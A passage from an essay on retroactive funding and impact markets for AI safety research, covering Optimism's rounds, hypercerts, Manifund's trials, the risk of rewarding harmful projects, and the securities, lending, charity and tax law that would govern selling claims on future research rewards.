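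In *Retro Funding S7*, cerv1.eth reports that voters were choosing between whole scoring formulas by the seventh round. This can work for software on a blockchain, where every transaction leaves a public record. An alignment funder could count citations or the companies using a method, but a method may be popular because it is cheap and makes models look safe.

Even with so much data, the organisers struggled to tell whether the whole programme was working. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, looks at several Ethereum schemes that had given away more than $150 million and still lists measuring results among the unsolved problems.

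In January 2026, Optimism paused the programme for at least 12 months to concentrate on its main software and on business customers, according to its *Season 9* (2026). About 775 million OP was still set aside for future rounds, more than ten times what it had paid out, and the foundation said it might use the tokens for something else. By mid-year it had also suspended the voters' assembly indefinitely and planned to ask for control of the treasury, according to Optimism's *Governance Update #12*.

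Earlier winners lost nothing by this. But an investor who had paid a programmer in 2025 for a share of what their software might earn in the next round would have received nothing in 2026, even if the software had been a great success. Optimism had looked like one of the most reliable retro funders available because it had a large reserve and had made regular payments for four years, but it still changed its mind when its business plans changed.

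Owocki (2026), in *Retroactive Funding*, calls the method the most widely adopted new way to pay for public goods and notes that three other blockchain networks, Filecoin, Celo and Pocket Network, have copied it. One reason he gives is that judging results takes less mental effort than judging proposals. That may be true when the result is software with thousands of users, but Optimism's repeated changes to the voting suggest that judging results was still a lot of work.

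### Hypercerts

Certificates also need a record of who owns what, or a founder could sell the credit for one project twice. Hypercerts are digital certificates intended to prevent this. Each identifies a piece of work, and the certificate's owner can sell parts of it and trace who has held it. Mehta's project in India used them.

The hypercert format doesn't commit anyone to buying. Hypercerts' guide *Retrospective Impact Funding* expects the people who benefit from a project to buy its hypercerts later from the early funders, but says this works only if buyers give believable signals in advance. The guide advises against retrospective funding for work that could do serious harm and for work whose value is clear at the start. In the second case, people learn little by waiting, and a grant is simpler.

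Hypercerts are a usable way to keep records, but they don't reduce the shortage of buyers. There don't seem to be any published figures on how often retroactive funders have bought hypercerts from investors, or what those investors earned. A spreadsheet would probably work as well for a market as small as Manifund's. A shared register would be more useful if several foundations were buying certificates from sellers they didn't know.

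### Manifund's verdict on small trials

In early 2024 Manifund still hadn't found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions. Two years later, at a conference whose speakers included Christiano, Alexander and Oliver Habryka, Chen proposed a session on the future of impact markets, but nobody signed up for it.

*what happened to impact markets*, published by Manifund in 2026, abandons the original plan of proving the idea through small trials. At that size the complications weren't worth it, because people with the judgement of a good startup investor are scarce and coordinating everyone is expensive. For example, five judges spending an hour on each of 18 projects would take 90 hours, which at $50 an hour is $4,500, or 14% of what Alexander paid for the results. At the same rate, an investor who spends three hours choosing a project for $500 uses time worth 30% of the stake.

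These costs would matter much less for larger projects. Spending $4,500 to judge $3 million of research would be a bargain, though the judges would surely need more than an hour each. Manifund still believes that markets are the best way to coordinate large-scale giving, and hopes that AI models will make it cheaper to price unusual assets. But nobody has run a large trial with investors, so Manifund's case for running one rests mainly on how well markets work elsewhere.

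### Shares in a company

Manifund suggests using an ordinary company instead. Suppose two researchers set one up to develop tests for deception in AI models. A small safety fund pays $200,000 for a fifth of the shares, which values the company at $1 million. Two years later the tests work well, and a large foundation wants to reward the people who made them possible.

The foundation could pay the company a prize of $2 million. If the company paid all of it out to its shareholders, the fund would get $400,000 before tax, twice its investment, and the researchers would share the rest. But the directors might prefer to spend the prize on the next project. A shareholder with a fifth of the votes usually can't stop them, so the fund would own part of a richer company but receive no cash.

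Alternatively, the foundation could buy the fund's shares. At a company valuation of $2 million, it would pay the same $400,000, but directly to the fund. The researchers would get no cash unless they sold some shares too. If the foundation also wanted to pay for more research, it could buy new shares from the company. Startups often combine both kinds of sale when they raise money.

A company could also sell AI developers access to its tests, so the fund could profit even if no donor ever gave a prize. This would remove the biggest weakness of the certificate trials, which had only one or a few possible buyers. It would also change the investors' incentives, because a customer might pay more for a test that its models pass than for one that finds new problems, and shareholders would benefit from either sale.

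Shares cover everything the company does, which helps when research is hard to define beforehand. If the deception tests failed but led to a good way of monitoring models, the fund would still own a fifth of it. If a certificate covered only the tests, the fund and the researchers might have to argue about whether the new method counted.

None of this helps early donors to nonprofits such as METR, MATS and Lightcone. Someone who gave one of them $200,000 in its first year can't claim a fifth of a later award, however much the gift helped. Manifund's impact equity so far exists only in demonstrations with imaginary dollars.

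A company also suits a lone researcher badly. If forming it, keeping accounts and filing tax returns cost $5,000, that would be 10% of a $50,000 budget but only 0.5% of a $1 million budget. The researcher might take a job after nine months, leaving the investors with shares in an inactive company. If a reward came ten years later, the foundation would probably want to pay the person who did the work. The investors would have a claim on the reward only if the company still existed and owned the right to it.

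University researchers have a different problem, because their employer may own their work. They could sell a personal share of a future prize more easily than shares in a company built on work they don't own.

A reader of Manifund's account suggested some less ambitious ways to reward past work. One was to limit a market to people who had completed a particular fellowship. Chen liked this but thought a market with tight enough limits would just be a prize. Another was to pay generously for large amounts of work that applicants had finished before applying. Chen was willing to help a donor do this, though Manifund had little money of its own.

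The reader also proposed giving the best grantees extra money to use however they wished. Chen thought Coefficient Giving was already moving in this direction by making very large grants to research groups such as Redwood and letting them spend some of the money as they chose. This rewards a group with a good record without requiring it to sell anything, but the people who paid for its first projects get nothing back.

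## The risk of funding harmful projects

Someone who buys a share of a research reward can lose only what they paid for it, however much damage the research does. If the project is disastrous, the share is worth nothing, just as it would be if the project were useless. In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022), the forum writer Ofer and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that investors might therefore fund a project even if everyone expects it to do more harm than good.

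Suppose a project has an even chance of doing $10 million of good or $20 million of damage. On average it does $5 million of damage (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20). But if a retro funder will pay the full value of a success, the certificate is worth $5 million (0.5 × 10), ignoring the wait for payment, and its price stays the same however large the possible damage is. If the project costs $1 million, an investor can expect a large profit from funding it, even if they agree it shouldn't happen.

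| Damage if the project goes badly | Average effect on the world | Value of the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$5 million | $5 million |
| $20 million | −$5 million | $5 million |
| $2 billion | −$995 million | $5 million |

Denis Drescher, a founder of the startup Impact Markets, named this problem "distribution mismatch" because investors' profits are distributed differently from the project's effects. The problem is worst when the possible damage is human extinction, since investors couldn't have spent the money in that case.

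Dangerous projects might also be overrepresented among those that need a market to get funded. Ofer imagined donors pledging $10 million to buy certificates in five years instead of making grants now. The grants would have gone to projects the donors expected to do good, while investors would back anything that might look good later, including projects that every grantmaker had rejected as too risky. Ofer accepted that investors would also find excellent projects that grantmakers had missed, but a certificate's price doesn't distinguish these from the dangerous ones.

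### Safety research that speeds up AI

Alignment researchers often can't tell whether a result will make AI safer or mainly more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, began partly as alignment research. It then helped OpenAI turn a language model into ChatGPT, and safety researchers still disagree about whether it did more good than harm. A retroactive funder who liked how well it made models follow instructions might have paid a lot for it without deducting anything for its possible role in speeding up the AI race.

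A certificate could also let even someone without a company profit from publishing a post with an insight about building AGI. Ofer thought almost all alignment researchers would agree that if such a post changed the course of AI, the change would have more than a 10% chance of being extremely harmful.

A certificate's price depends on the most that any future funder might pay, so careful funders can't lower it much by refusing to buy. In Ofer's example, if investors at OpenAI's founding had seen a 10% chance that someone would later pay $1 billion for its certificates, they would have been worth about $100 million, even if everyone at the time had thought the company was a bad idea.

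Having several possible payers makes a claim on good research safer for investors, but it also makes harmful research easier to sell. If ten funders each have an independent 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is a 40% chance that at least one will buy it. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of many people who can each act alone determines the outcome.

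Some supporters of impact markets shared this worry. In early 2022 a cryptocurrency investor who had committed about $200,000 to alignment over two years wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they planned to sell certificates for successful projects and use the money for more grants. A commenter who was designing such markets replied that current designs would probably make the alignment problem worse overall. The commenter argued that AI progress relies heavily on shared knowledge and software, which these markets are meant to reward, and that investors would care mostly about the next few years, while the harm might come much later.

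The commenter became more hopeful after talking to other designers, partly because AI companies already seemed to share most of what they knew, which left little for a market to speed up. That argument is weaker now that the leading companies keep many of their methods secret.

### Paying for what looked good at the start

The startup's main answer was a rule for retro funders called attributed impact. The founders of Impact Markets summarized the rule as requiring a project to look "morally good, positive-sum, and non-risky before the action takes place".

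The full definition (version 0.3) treats impact as the gains from moral trade, roughly what people with conflicting values gain by cooperating instead of working against each other. It includes the interests of every being that matters morally, whenever and wherever they live, and assigns positive value only to actions that looked robustly good in advance. It also compares the project with an ordinary course of events, so that a hacker can't attack a network every week and then sell the credit for stopping.

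Attributed impact is the lower of the value people could reasonably have expected from a project at the start and the value it seems to have now. If the project with even odds succeeds, these values are −$5 million and $10 million, so the funder pays nothing. Investors who foresee this don't invest.

The retro funder knows that the project worked, but has to judge how it looked years earlier. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt expected hindsight bias to make funders too generous. If a funder who has seen the success concludes that the project had a 75% chance of succeeding, they will calculate its expected value as $2.5 million (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20). The funder pays that amount, which makes the certificate worth $1.25 million at the start. The rule has cut the price by three-quarters, but a project costing $1 million could still attract investors. Forecasts recorded before the work began would help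 the funder remember how risky it had looked.

Taken literally, the rule would also discourage investors from backing good long shots. A harmless project with a 10% chance of doing $10 million of good has an expected value of $1 million. The funder would pay at most that amount, and only if the project succeeded, so an investor's expected payment would be at most $100,000. A funder could instead use the early estimate only to decide whether to pay, and base the amount on the results. Long shots that succeeded would then get their full reward, but so would any harmful project that the funder had misjudged.

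Nobody can force funders to follow the rule, and Ofer and Cotton-Barratt thought some would prefer simpler advice, such as buying whatever impact they like. If investors think there is a 20% chance that one such funder will pay the full $10 million after a success, the certificate is worth $1 million even if everyone else refuses to buy it.

A project can also become riskier after investors have bought in. The founders of a failing safety organisation might try something reckless, because only a spectacular success could still make their certificates valuable. The founders of Impact Markets replied that a certificate doesn't cover actions it doesn't describe, and that they planned to focus on papers, articles and other texts. This would address the risk for a finished paper, but not for a vague certificate, as Ofer pointed out, or for shares in a company, which cover whatever the company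 does next.

### Screening and removing certificates

The people running a market could refuse to list dangerous projects. The founders of Impact Markets considered reading every certificate and admitting only researchers or investors they had invited. One worried commenter suggested marking each certificate with a red cross until an auditor had checked it for long-term harm.

Screeners have to predict harm, which brings back part of the work that retrospective payment was supposed to avoid. Scott Alexander accepts this in his essay *Impact Markets* (2022), though he thinks it's somewhat easier to spot possible bad effects than to predict success. He imagines a $1 million malaria project with a one in four chance of giving everyone in Senegal cancer. Medical reviewers have some idea how to look for a side effect like that, but a reviewer of alignment research would have to guess whether a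 paper will help safety researchers more than it helps people building stronger AI.

Even a small contest can attract entries that are hard to judge. A member of the Impact Markets team looked through one contest's entries on behalf of Ofer and Cotton-Barratt. The entry that seemed most dangerous was an essay on the future of nuclear war, which might inspire someone to do harm, but the team member thought it could also be the most valuable.

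Hypercerts recommends a simpler rule that excludes all work that might do serious harm, because an open system with no government behind it can't impose penalties afterwards. But Ofer thinks most projects with a substantial chance of preventing an existential catastrophe also have a substantial chance of causing one. This seems too pessimistic about, say, a study of how often models deceive their users. Even if the claim is only partly true, though, the rule would exclude much of the work that safety funders care about most.

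People with rejected projects could also look for a less careful market. The founders of Impact Markets compared themselves to bazaar owners worried about stolen goods. If their security is good enough, thieves will sell elsewhere and the bazaar won't increase theft. Ofer answered that hardly anyone was then paying for existential-risk work in this way, so rejected projects had no other market to go to yet. A successful market might lead someone to start one.

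Operators who discover a problem late can still remove the certificate. Investors who expect removal half the time would pay $2.5 million instead of $5 million for the certificate with even odds. But by the time a certificate is removed, the researcher may have spent the money and published the paper, and a funder who likes the result can still pay for it privately. Removal also wipes out the holders' investment, so operators will be under pressure to leave a doubtful certificate alone. On a public blockchain, they may not be able to delete it.

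### Rewards for exposing bad projects

Operators don't have to find every problem themselves if other people can earn money by finding them. Ofer explains why short selling, a bet that a price will fall, doesn't provide this incentive. If a harmful project has a 10% chance of ending up with a certificate worth $1 million, the certificate is correctly priced at $100,000. Someone who bets on a lower price will lose money on average, even if they are right about the harm.

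The startup's other idea was to let critics sell certificates for their exposés. This is more promising because it rewards critics for finding harm rather than a wrong price. A retro funder who wants a safe market has to judge whether each accusation is true and pay for the good ones.

In alignment, publicly accusing a project of being harmful could increase the harm. A critic who explains that an obscure paper contains a way to train much stronger models draws attention to the method, so critics would need to report such cases privately. Many researchers are also reluctant to criticise colleagues, and a reward might not change that in a small field where the colleague may review their next grant application.

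### Deposits and insurance

All these remedies try to stop harmful projects from earning a reward. A deposit would also make someone pay for the harm. A commenter called harsimony, replying to Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, suggested that everyone seeking retrospective funding put down money, which the retro funder could destroy if the project turned out badly.

For the $1 million project with even odds, investors expect a $4 million profit and would lose the deposit half the time, so the deposit would have to exceed $8 million to deter them. A researcher who is selling a claim because they can't pay their rent can't put down $8 million. Investors could put it down for them, but would have to tie up eight times the cost of the research.

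Insurance would tie up less money. James Payor proposed that insurers sell put options, which would let buyers hand certificates with negative value to the insurer. Each insurer would have to own enough good certificates to outweigh the bad ones. In another version, the seller must buy insurance against the full cost of any harm. The insurer estimates the risk beforehand, and a trusted board later decides how much damage the project did. A fair premium for the project with even odds would be $10 million, so nobody would fund it.

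The seller has to buy the policy before starting work, because if they could wait until they wanted to sell, they would insure only the projects that had gone well. The board would also need to establish what caused the harm, and it's hard to see how anyone could prove that one paper had brought dangerous AI two months closer.

Insurers also can't lose more than they own. Take an insurer with $100 million and a project with a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage. The average damage is $1 billion, but the insurer's average loss is only $1 million, so it could make a profit by charging slightly more than $1 million. Insurance would therefore work reasonably well for moderate harm but very badly for the catastrophes that safety researchers worry about. Sellers would also choose whichever insurer was least worried about the risk.

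### How grants and company shares compare

Defenders of impact markets reply that other kinds of funding have the same fault. One enthusiastic grantmaker can pay for a harmful project, and shareholders can't lose more than they invested, however much damage their company does. Governments allow this limited liability because it encourages people to back new ventures. The founders of Impact Markets added that prizes have this fault too, but don't seem to cause catastrophes regularly.

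This reply works fairly well for AI capabilities. A researcher who discovers how to build stronger models can already get rich by joining or starting an AI company. A few million dollars in certificates would add little to that incentive, although a certificate might reward the researcher for publishing the discovery.

A grant requires at least one person to think that the project is a good idea. As Ofer noted, a certificate can fund a project that nobody thinks is a good idea. The investor only needs to believe that it might succeed and that someone will then like the result. A startup's investors may care just as little about whether the company is a good idea, but people can sue a company that hurts them, and most companies start small and grow only if things go well. A published insight, by contrast, can't be withdrawn if it turns out to be harmful.

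Making the claim tradable lets more people act alone. A risky project no longer needs a rich donor who already believes in it, because investors can fund it in the hope that such a donor will appear within ten years. If one investor loses confidence, a more optimistic one can buy them out.

A tradable claim also gives its holders a reason to promote the project. A grantmaker earns nothing when another foundation later admires their grantee. But if a certificate would sell for $10 million to a willing funder, raising the chance of a sale from 20% to 40% is worth $2 million to its holder. The holder could spend some of that on publicising the benefits, playing down the dangers or recruiting funders who scrutinise projects less. Alexander worried that investors would gradually gain influence over foundations, as defence contractors have over the US military.

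The market's founders could have the same conflict of interest if they hoped to sell the credit for creating the market. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt wanted donors to fund the creation of the market only in advance. Impact Markets had already accepted entries about impact markets in its first contest, but its founders were willing to exclude such entries in future.

The founders also doubted that investors would put much money into a project that no major funder had said it wanted. The trials so far support them, since investors have been hard to find even for harmless projects. Ofer replied that this would change if retro funders were spending billions. The danger is therefore small at present but would grow with the market.

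A foundation could avoid much of the added risk by making its claims non-transferable, naming itself as the only payer, and publishing a list of work it won't reward. Investors would then have little to gain from finding a more careless buyer. But they would have to hold each claim until the foundation decided, and if it refused to pay, they couldn't sell the claim to anyone else.

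## Legal obstacles

Nearly every protection discussed so far would be a term in a contract, and such a term is useful only if the law permits the sale and a court will enforce the term. Suppose a researcher in California sells 10% of any rewards they receive for their safety work over the next ten years. Fifty people each pay $200 through a website, for a total of $10,000. No American court appears to have ruled on a sale like this, so anyone planning one has to rely on law developed in other contexts, including orange groves, student loans and lawsuits.

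### Is the claim a security?

Anyone who sells a security in the United States must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption. The legal definition of a security covers stocks and bonds, as well as broader categories such as an "investment contract" and a "certificate of interest or participation in any profit-sharing agreement". The second phrase sounds much like a 10% share of a prize. Calling the claim a certificate or a donation wouldn't avoid these rules, because courts judge a deal by its economic reality rather than its name.

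Most disputes are about investment contracts. In *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), a Florida company sold strips of orange grove to buyers who mostly left the company to grow and market the fruit. The Supreme Court held that these sales were investment contracts because the buyers put money into a common enterprise and expected profits from other people's efforts. *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), issued by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates derivatives markets, confirms that a deal must meet all of these conditions to be an investment contract. Some earlier SEC statements had suggested that a common enterprise was optional.

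The fifty buyers clearly invest money. Whether they join a common enterprise depends partly on where the case is heard, because federal courts define the term differently. Some courts require investors to pool their money and share gains and losses, while others accept a single investor whose gains and losses are tied to the seller's. Fifty people who fund the same work and split the same 10% would probably meet either definition. One investor who bought the whole 10% privately might not meet the definition in a court that requires pooling. So selling to many small investors would limit each one's influence, but it would also make the claim look more like a security.

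The buyers also depend on the researcher's efforts for any profit. The researcher could reply that the buyers mainly want to support safety research. Frank DeGeorge, head of the poker-staking site YouStake, similarly told Motherboard that many backers "really don't care about a return on investment" and wanted the excitement of following a player. But courts mostly consider what the seller led buyers to expect. On a rival site, one backer made $1,200 from a $60 share in a single tournament, and a site that advertised returns like that would have trouble arguing that its users were not mainly seeking profit.

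Claims on finished work are less likely to count as securities. *SEC v. Life Partners* (1996) concerned a firm that sold interests in the life insurance policies of terminally ill people. An appeals court in Washington, DC, held that these weren't securities, because the investors' profit depended on when the insured people died rather than on anything the firm did after the sale. Similarly, a buyer's profit from a claim on a published paper depends on a foundation's decision, which the researcher may no longer be able to influence. But in 2005 an appeals court in Atlanta held that interests in similar policies were securities, because it also counted the seller's work before the sale.

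### The inquiry into YouStake

YouStake is the nearest precedent, since it let poker players sell strangers a share of their prizes online. The SEC investigated it for nearly two years, which all but shut down its live operations, according to Ifrah Law (2018), the firm that represented it. YouStake asked a federal court for a ruling in its favour. On 18 December 2017 the SEC's enforcement staff told YouStake's lawyers that they had finished and didn't intend to recommend any action. The court closed YouStake's own case three days later.

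YouStake's lawyers quoted the SEC as saying it was "not now contending" that the business sold securities, but the SEC also told the court that it hadn't decided the question. The staff's decision to drop one inquiry doesn't stop the SEC from suing another site, or stop a disappointed buyer from suing.

A research market would also look more like an investment than YouStake did. A poker tournament is over within days and the organiser almost always pays the prize, so a backer has little reason to trade the share. A ten-year claim with a secondary market would attract people who only want a return. Few small websites could survive a two-year SEC investigation, even if the agency took no action.

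### Ways to sell to fifty people

If the claim is a security, the researcher can still sell it without a full registration. One exemption allows a private sale to any number of accredited investors, broadly people with an income above $200,000 or wealth above $1 million excluding their home. It also allows up to 35 other buyers, but the seller can't advertise. A second exemption permits advertising if every buyer is accredited and the seller takes reasonable steps to check. Manifund admits only accredited investors to its certificates, which fits the second exemption but excludes most people who might want to invest a small amount, such as $200.

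Regulation Crowdfunding is the closest fit for selling to fifty ordinary buyers. It lets a business raise up to $5 million a year from the public through a registered broker or funding portal. The seller must be an organisation formed under US law, so the researcher would probably have to set up a company first. Buyers generally can't resell for a year. If the website also ran a secondary market, it would usually have to register as a broker or a trading system, because it would be matching buyers and sellers of securities.

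If a researcher illegally sells unregistered claims, the buyers usually have a year to demand their money back with interest. They could keep the claims if the research was going well and ask for the $10,000 back if it wasn't, by which time the researcher would have spent it.

Putting the claim on a blockchain wouldn't help much. Chapman's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Interpretation on Crypto Assets* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the legal status of a token sale depends on the issuer's promises rather than the token's technology. In August 2026 the SEC proposed two new exemptions for crypto offerings, one for up to $5 million over four years and one for up to $75 million in any 12 months. According to WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026), they would apply only to tokens that aren't securities in themselves. A token that pays its holder part of a researcher's rewards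 probably is a security. The SEC took comments until 20 October and doesn't appear to have adopted the rules yet. The CLARITY Act, a broader bill on crypto markets, lost a Senate vote in September, as NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reported.

In Britain, the main worry would be that the fifty buyers had joined a collective investment scheme. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 defines this broadly as an arrangement in which people share the profits from property that they don't manage day to day. Only an authorised firm may run one. An unauthorised person usually also needs an authorised firm's approval to advertise such an investment to the public, and breaking this rule is a crime.

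### How income shares became loans

A contract that is a security for the buyer can also be a loan to the seller. Better Future Forward, an American nonprofit, offered students up to $35,000 in return for a share of their later income, and told them in its forms that this was not a loan. In 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued an order against it. Federal law defines credit partly as the right to incur a debt and defer its payment, and the bureau held that the agreements fit this definition even though students owed nothing while their income was below a set floor.

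One of the contracts worked a lot like a loan. A student could end it early by paying up to a cap, which started at 110% of the money advanced and grew by 4.5% a year. Someone who took $10,000 and changed their mind the next week would have had to pay about $11,000. The CFPB treated the extra $1,000 as an illegal penalty for early repayment and made Better Future Forward remove it, but imposed no fine because the nonprofit had cooperated.

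The CFPB used the same reasoning against BloomTech in 2024. It calculated a finance charge of about $4,000, the difference between the course's $20,000 cash price and what students who completed their agreements had typically paid. A single missed payment could make the full $30,000 cap due at once. According to the CFPB's *BloomTech Inc. and Austen Allred*, the contracts lacked a required notice that preserves a student's legal claims against anyone who later buys the agreement. Under the same requirement, if a training programme lied about its results, trainees might be able to use the lie as a defence against investors who had bought a pool of their contracts.

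The fifty buyers have good arguments that their claim isn't a consumer loan. The researcher owes nothing unless a reward arrives. The federal Truth in Lending Act exempts credit for business purposes, so money for computing time is more likely to be exempt than money for rent. The Act also generally applies only to someone who made more than 25 such loans in the previous year, and each buyer has made one. But a website or fund that signed its own contracts with 30 researchers a year could pass that threshold.

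The first argument doesn't always succeed. In 2015 the Colorado Supreme Court held that advances to people with lawsuits were loans under state law, even though the recipients didn't have to make up the difference if they won too little to repay the full amount. Fernando Tatis Jr.'s case doesn't settle whether advances to baseball players are loans, because he objected too late.

### States take over

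Federal policy has become uncertain since those orders. The government has severely cut back the CFPB, and in The Consumer Finance Podcast's *Point-of-Sale Finance Series* (2026) the lawyer Jeremy Sairsingh was unsure whether the agency's current leadership would still treat ISAs as credit. State regulators increasingly treat them that way. A ten-year claim signed in 2026 would outlast the current administration by seven years, so investors shouldn't rely much on this administration's attitude.

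California has the strictest rule for this example. Since February 2025, the California Code of Regulations' *Advances Under the California Financing Law* (2025) has treated any advance that a consumer repays from wages or "other compensation for services" as a loan, even if the buyer can't recover the money when the income never comes. The rule clearly covers a share of all earnings. A prize is harder to classify, because payment for a study that a foundation commissioned looks like compensation for services, while a surprise award for an old paper doesn't.

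The state also began requiring companies that provide private education financing, including ISAs, to register with its financial regulator (DFPI, 2024; Law360, *A Closer Look at California Financial Regulators' 2026 Agenda*). A fund that paid people to attend a safety training programme would have to consider both rules.

The Illinois General Assembly passed a law specifically for education ISAs in 2025. *Public Act 104-0383* limits payments to 8% of income and exempts students from paying while they earn less than $47,000, a threshold that rises with inflation. Its definition of education includes living costs during any programme designed to raise someone's earning potential, so it could cover a fellowship for alignment researchers. The Student Borrower Protection Center, which opposed the bill, reports in *Illinois Senate Bill Creates Special Rules for Industry* (2025) that Better Future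 Forward had lobbied for it for years.

The law's limit on total cost would make most research claims unviable. Investors can't earn an effective annual rate above 9% or the ten-year Treasury yield plus six percentage points, whichever is higher. If the Treasury yield were 4%, the limit would be 10%, and a researcher who took $10,000 and made one payment four years later could owe at most $14,641. If investors gave $10,000 each to ten researchers and only one paid, they would need $100,000 from that person to break even. A project certificate would probably fall outside the law because it doesn't require regular payments based on income.

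Under Illinois's *Public Act 104-0504*, in force since June 2026, anyone who makes ten or fewer private education loans a year doesn't have to file an annual report, but must still certify the number of loans. The act defines an income share agreement as "a loan and debt", so even a small provider's agreements count as loans in Illinois.

### Selling money that nobody has earned yet

The buyers would prefer the foundation to send them their 10% directly, which would require the researcher to assign them the right to collect it. Lawmakers have long distrusted wage assignments because lenders used them to take workers' pay without going to court. A federal rule from the 1980s stops most consumer lenders from taking an assignment of future wages unless the borrower can cancel it at any time or it works as a regular payroll deduction. The Illinois statute *No assignment of wages* (2026) bars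 ISA providers from taking wage assignments at all. Someone who holds a share of all a researcher's earnings may therefore have to trust the researcher to pass the money on.

A researcher can't transfer a right to a prize before that right exists. But in *Tailby v Official Receiver* (1888), English judges held that if someone sells property they will acquire later, and the buyer has paid, the buyer's right takes effect when the seller acquires the property. American courts often reach a similar result. So if fifty buyers paid a researcher for 10% of a future award, they could have a right to that share once a foundation owes the award, but they couldn't force the foundation to make it.

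Bankruptcy is a serious risk for anyone who buys a share of all a researcher's earnings. In *Local Loan Co. v. Hunt* (1934), a man borrowed $300 and assigned part of his future wages as security. He then went bankrupt, and the lender tried to collect from what he earned afterwards. The Supreme Court refused to allow this, reasoning that bankruptcy should give an honest debtor "a clear field for future effort". A researcher who went bankrupt in the second year of a ten-year contract could probably keep everything they earned from later work. Buyers of a claim on rewards for a paper finished before the bankruptcy would have a better case, because the researcher would already have done the work.

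Student loans usually survive bankruptcy unless repaying them would cause undue hardship. The CFPB classed Better Future Forward's agreements as education loans but required the nonprofit to continue not opposing students who asked a bankruptcy court to cancel them. A claim that paid a researcher's living costs outside any course wouldn't normally have this protection from cancellation.

The rules of a prize can also forbid selling claims on it, which is why Open Philanthropy's permission mattered in its 2023 essay contest. A researcher who sells 10% of all rewards for ten years can't get permission for every prize in advance, because some of the prize committees don't exist yet.

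An employer might have a stronger right to the reward than the researcher. Technology companies usually require staff to sign over their inventions. California protects inventions that people make in their own time and without the company's equipment, but not if the invention relates to the employer's business. Alignment research relates to the business of any AI company. If a researcher sold 10% of their future rewards and then joined an AI company, and a foundation later paid the company for the researcher's work, the buyers would receive nothing. If the researcher received a bonus instead, the buyers' share would come from the researcher's pay, so the rules on wages and loans would apply.

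### The old ban on buying into lawsuits

Champerty means paying for someone else's lawsuit in return for a share of the winnings. Medieval English law banned it because judges feared powerful people would stir up cases for profit. England abolished the offence in 1967, though its courts can still refuse to enforce a contract that goes against public policy. American states differ. Minnesota's Supreme Court abandoned the ban in 2020, while Kentucky still treats such contracts as void. New York forbids buying a claim mainly to sue over it, but exempts purchases of $500,000 or more.

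The researcher's first sale shouldn't cause a problem, because no lawsuit exists yet. A problem could arise if a foundation signed a binding promise and refused to pay, and the fifty buyers then sold their claim to someone willing to sue. In New York, a specialist who bought the claim for $12,000 in order to sue could lose the case for that reason. The hedge funds that paid Burford millions for shares of the YPF claim were well above the price limit below which this rule applies. Holders of small research claims would therefore find it harder to sell when they most needed a buyer with good lawyers.

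Even where outside funding of lawsuits is legal, lawmakers and courts keep adding rules. New York recently capped what funders can take from individual plaintiffs, the federal court in New Jersey makes parties disclose who is paying for their case, and Georgia has required funders to register since January 2026. In 2025 Republican senators tried to use the budget bill to put a special tax of more than 30% on funders' profits, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the tax didn't belong in that bill.

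In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled, in a case brought by the truck maker PACCAR, that contracts giving a litigation funder a percentage of the damages fell under rules written for lawyers' fees. Most existing contracts of this kind didn't follow those rules, so they became unenforceable. In 2025 the Civil Justice Council, which advises the government, recommended reversing the decision. A British court could also reclassify a ten-year research claim long after investors had paid for it.

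### What a charity can pay for

Most of the likely buyers of finished safety research are charities, and American charities must serve the public and can benefit private people only incidentally. They can normally pay a researcher for useful work, as they pay other staff and contractors. It's harder to justify paying $18,000 to an investor who gives the charity only the credit for a finished project in return. The charity could argue that such payments encourage investors to fund more good projects, but the trials so far provide little evidence of this to persuade a sceptical tax official.

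A large reward can also create legal problems. *Impact Markets* mentions a safety researcher who might be worth $10 million a year to large foundations but earned an ordinary six-figure salary. Paying the full value would raise that person's income more than tenfold for the same work. A charity can award a large prize to an outsider if the rules are fair, but a researcher who helps run the charity may have to return anything above reasonable pay and owe a 25% tax on the excess.

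Manifund, itself a charity, says only that it makes investors donate their profits for "legal reasons". The private benefit rule is probably one of them, because a charity that lets nobody take money out is in little danger of enriching its investors. The restriction also makes it harder to argue that investors expect a profit in the sense that *Howey* requires. But Manifund tells investors in its guide that they can "earn profits off of your skill", and it admits only accredited investors, which suggests that it doesn't want to rely solely on the argument that they expect no profit.

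Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, have stricter rules. They can't buy anything from their own directors or major donors, even at a bargain price. In AI safety, the same few people are often both donors and investors, so this rule could easily block a purchase. If a foundation's main donor had put $5,000 into a project, the foundation couldn't later buy that donor's certificates. Private foundations also generally need the tax authority to approve their selection process before they give individuals research grants, although an unconditional prize for past work is usually exempt.

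A foundation could more easily join at the start. The law lets it make a programme-related investment, which must have a charitable purpose and can't have profit as a significant aim. The foundation could buy the researcher's whole 10% for $10,000 and put any return into its next grants. British charities have had a similar power to make "social investments" since 2016.

### Tax on the sale and the prize

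The $10,000 may be taxable as soon as the researcher receives it. Borrowed money isn't income, but in *Novoselsky v. Commissioner* (2020) the US Tax Court held that a lawyer owed tax on money from people who had backed his lawsuits, because he had to repay them only if he won. The researcher's deal looks similar. A 25% tax would leave $7,500 for the project. California might still treat the same money as a loan, so the researcher could face the disadvantages of both classifications.

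Americans pay income tax on nearly all prizes. Suppose a foundation pays $100,000 to a researcher, who passes $10,000 to the buyers. A self-employed researcher may be able to deduct that $10,000 as a business expense. An employee who won the prize on the side may not, because Congress has abolished most of the deductions they could have used. Without the deduction, an employee taxed at 30% would pay an extra $3,000. If they had sold 80% of the prize, they would keep $20,000 and owe $30,000 in tax.

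The foundation could reduce this risk by paying the investors' share directly, but that might not be enough. Since *Lucas v. Earl* (1930), American courts have often taxed people on earnings they signed away before they earned them. The husband in that case had given half his income to his wife. A researcher who sold a share at a fair price, and had already paid tax on the sale, would have a much better argument, but a group of fifty people with $200 each at stake is unlikely to pay a lawyer to test it.

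### Three contracts compared

The fifty buyers could get their 10% through a share of all the researcher's earnings, a certificate for one project, or stock in a company.

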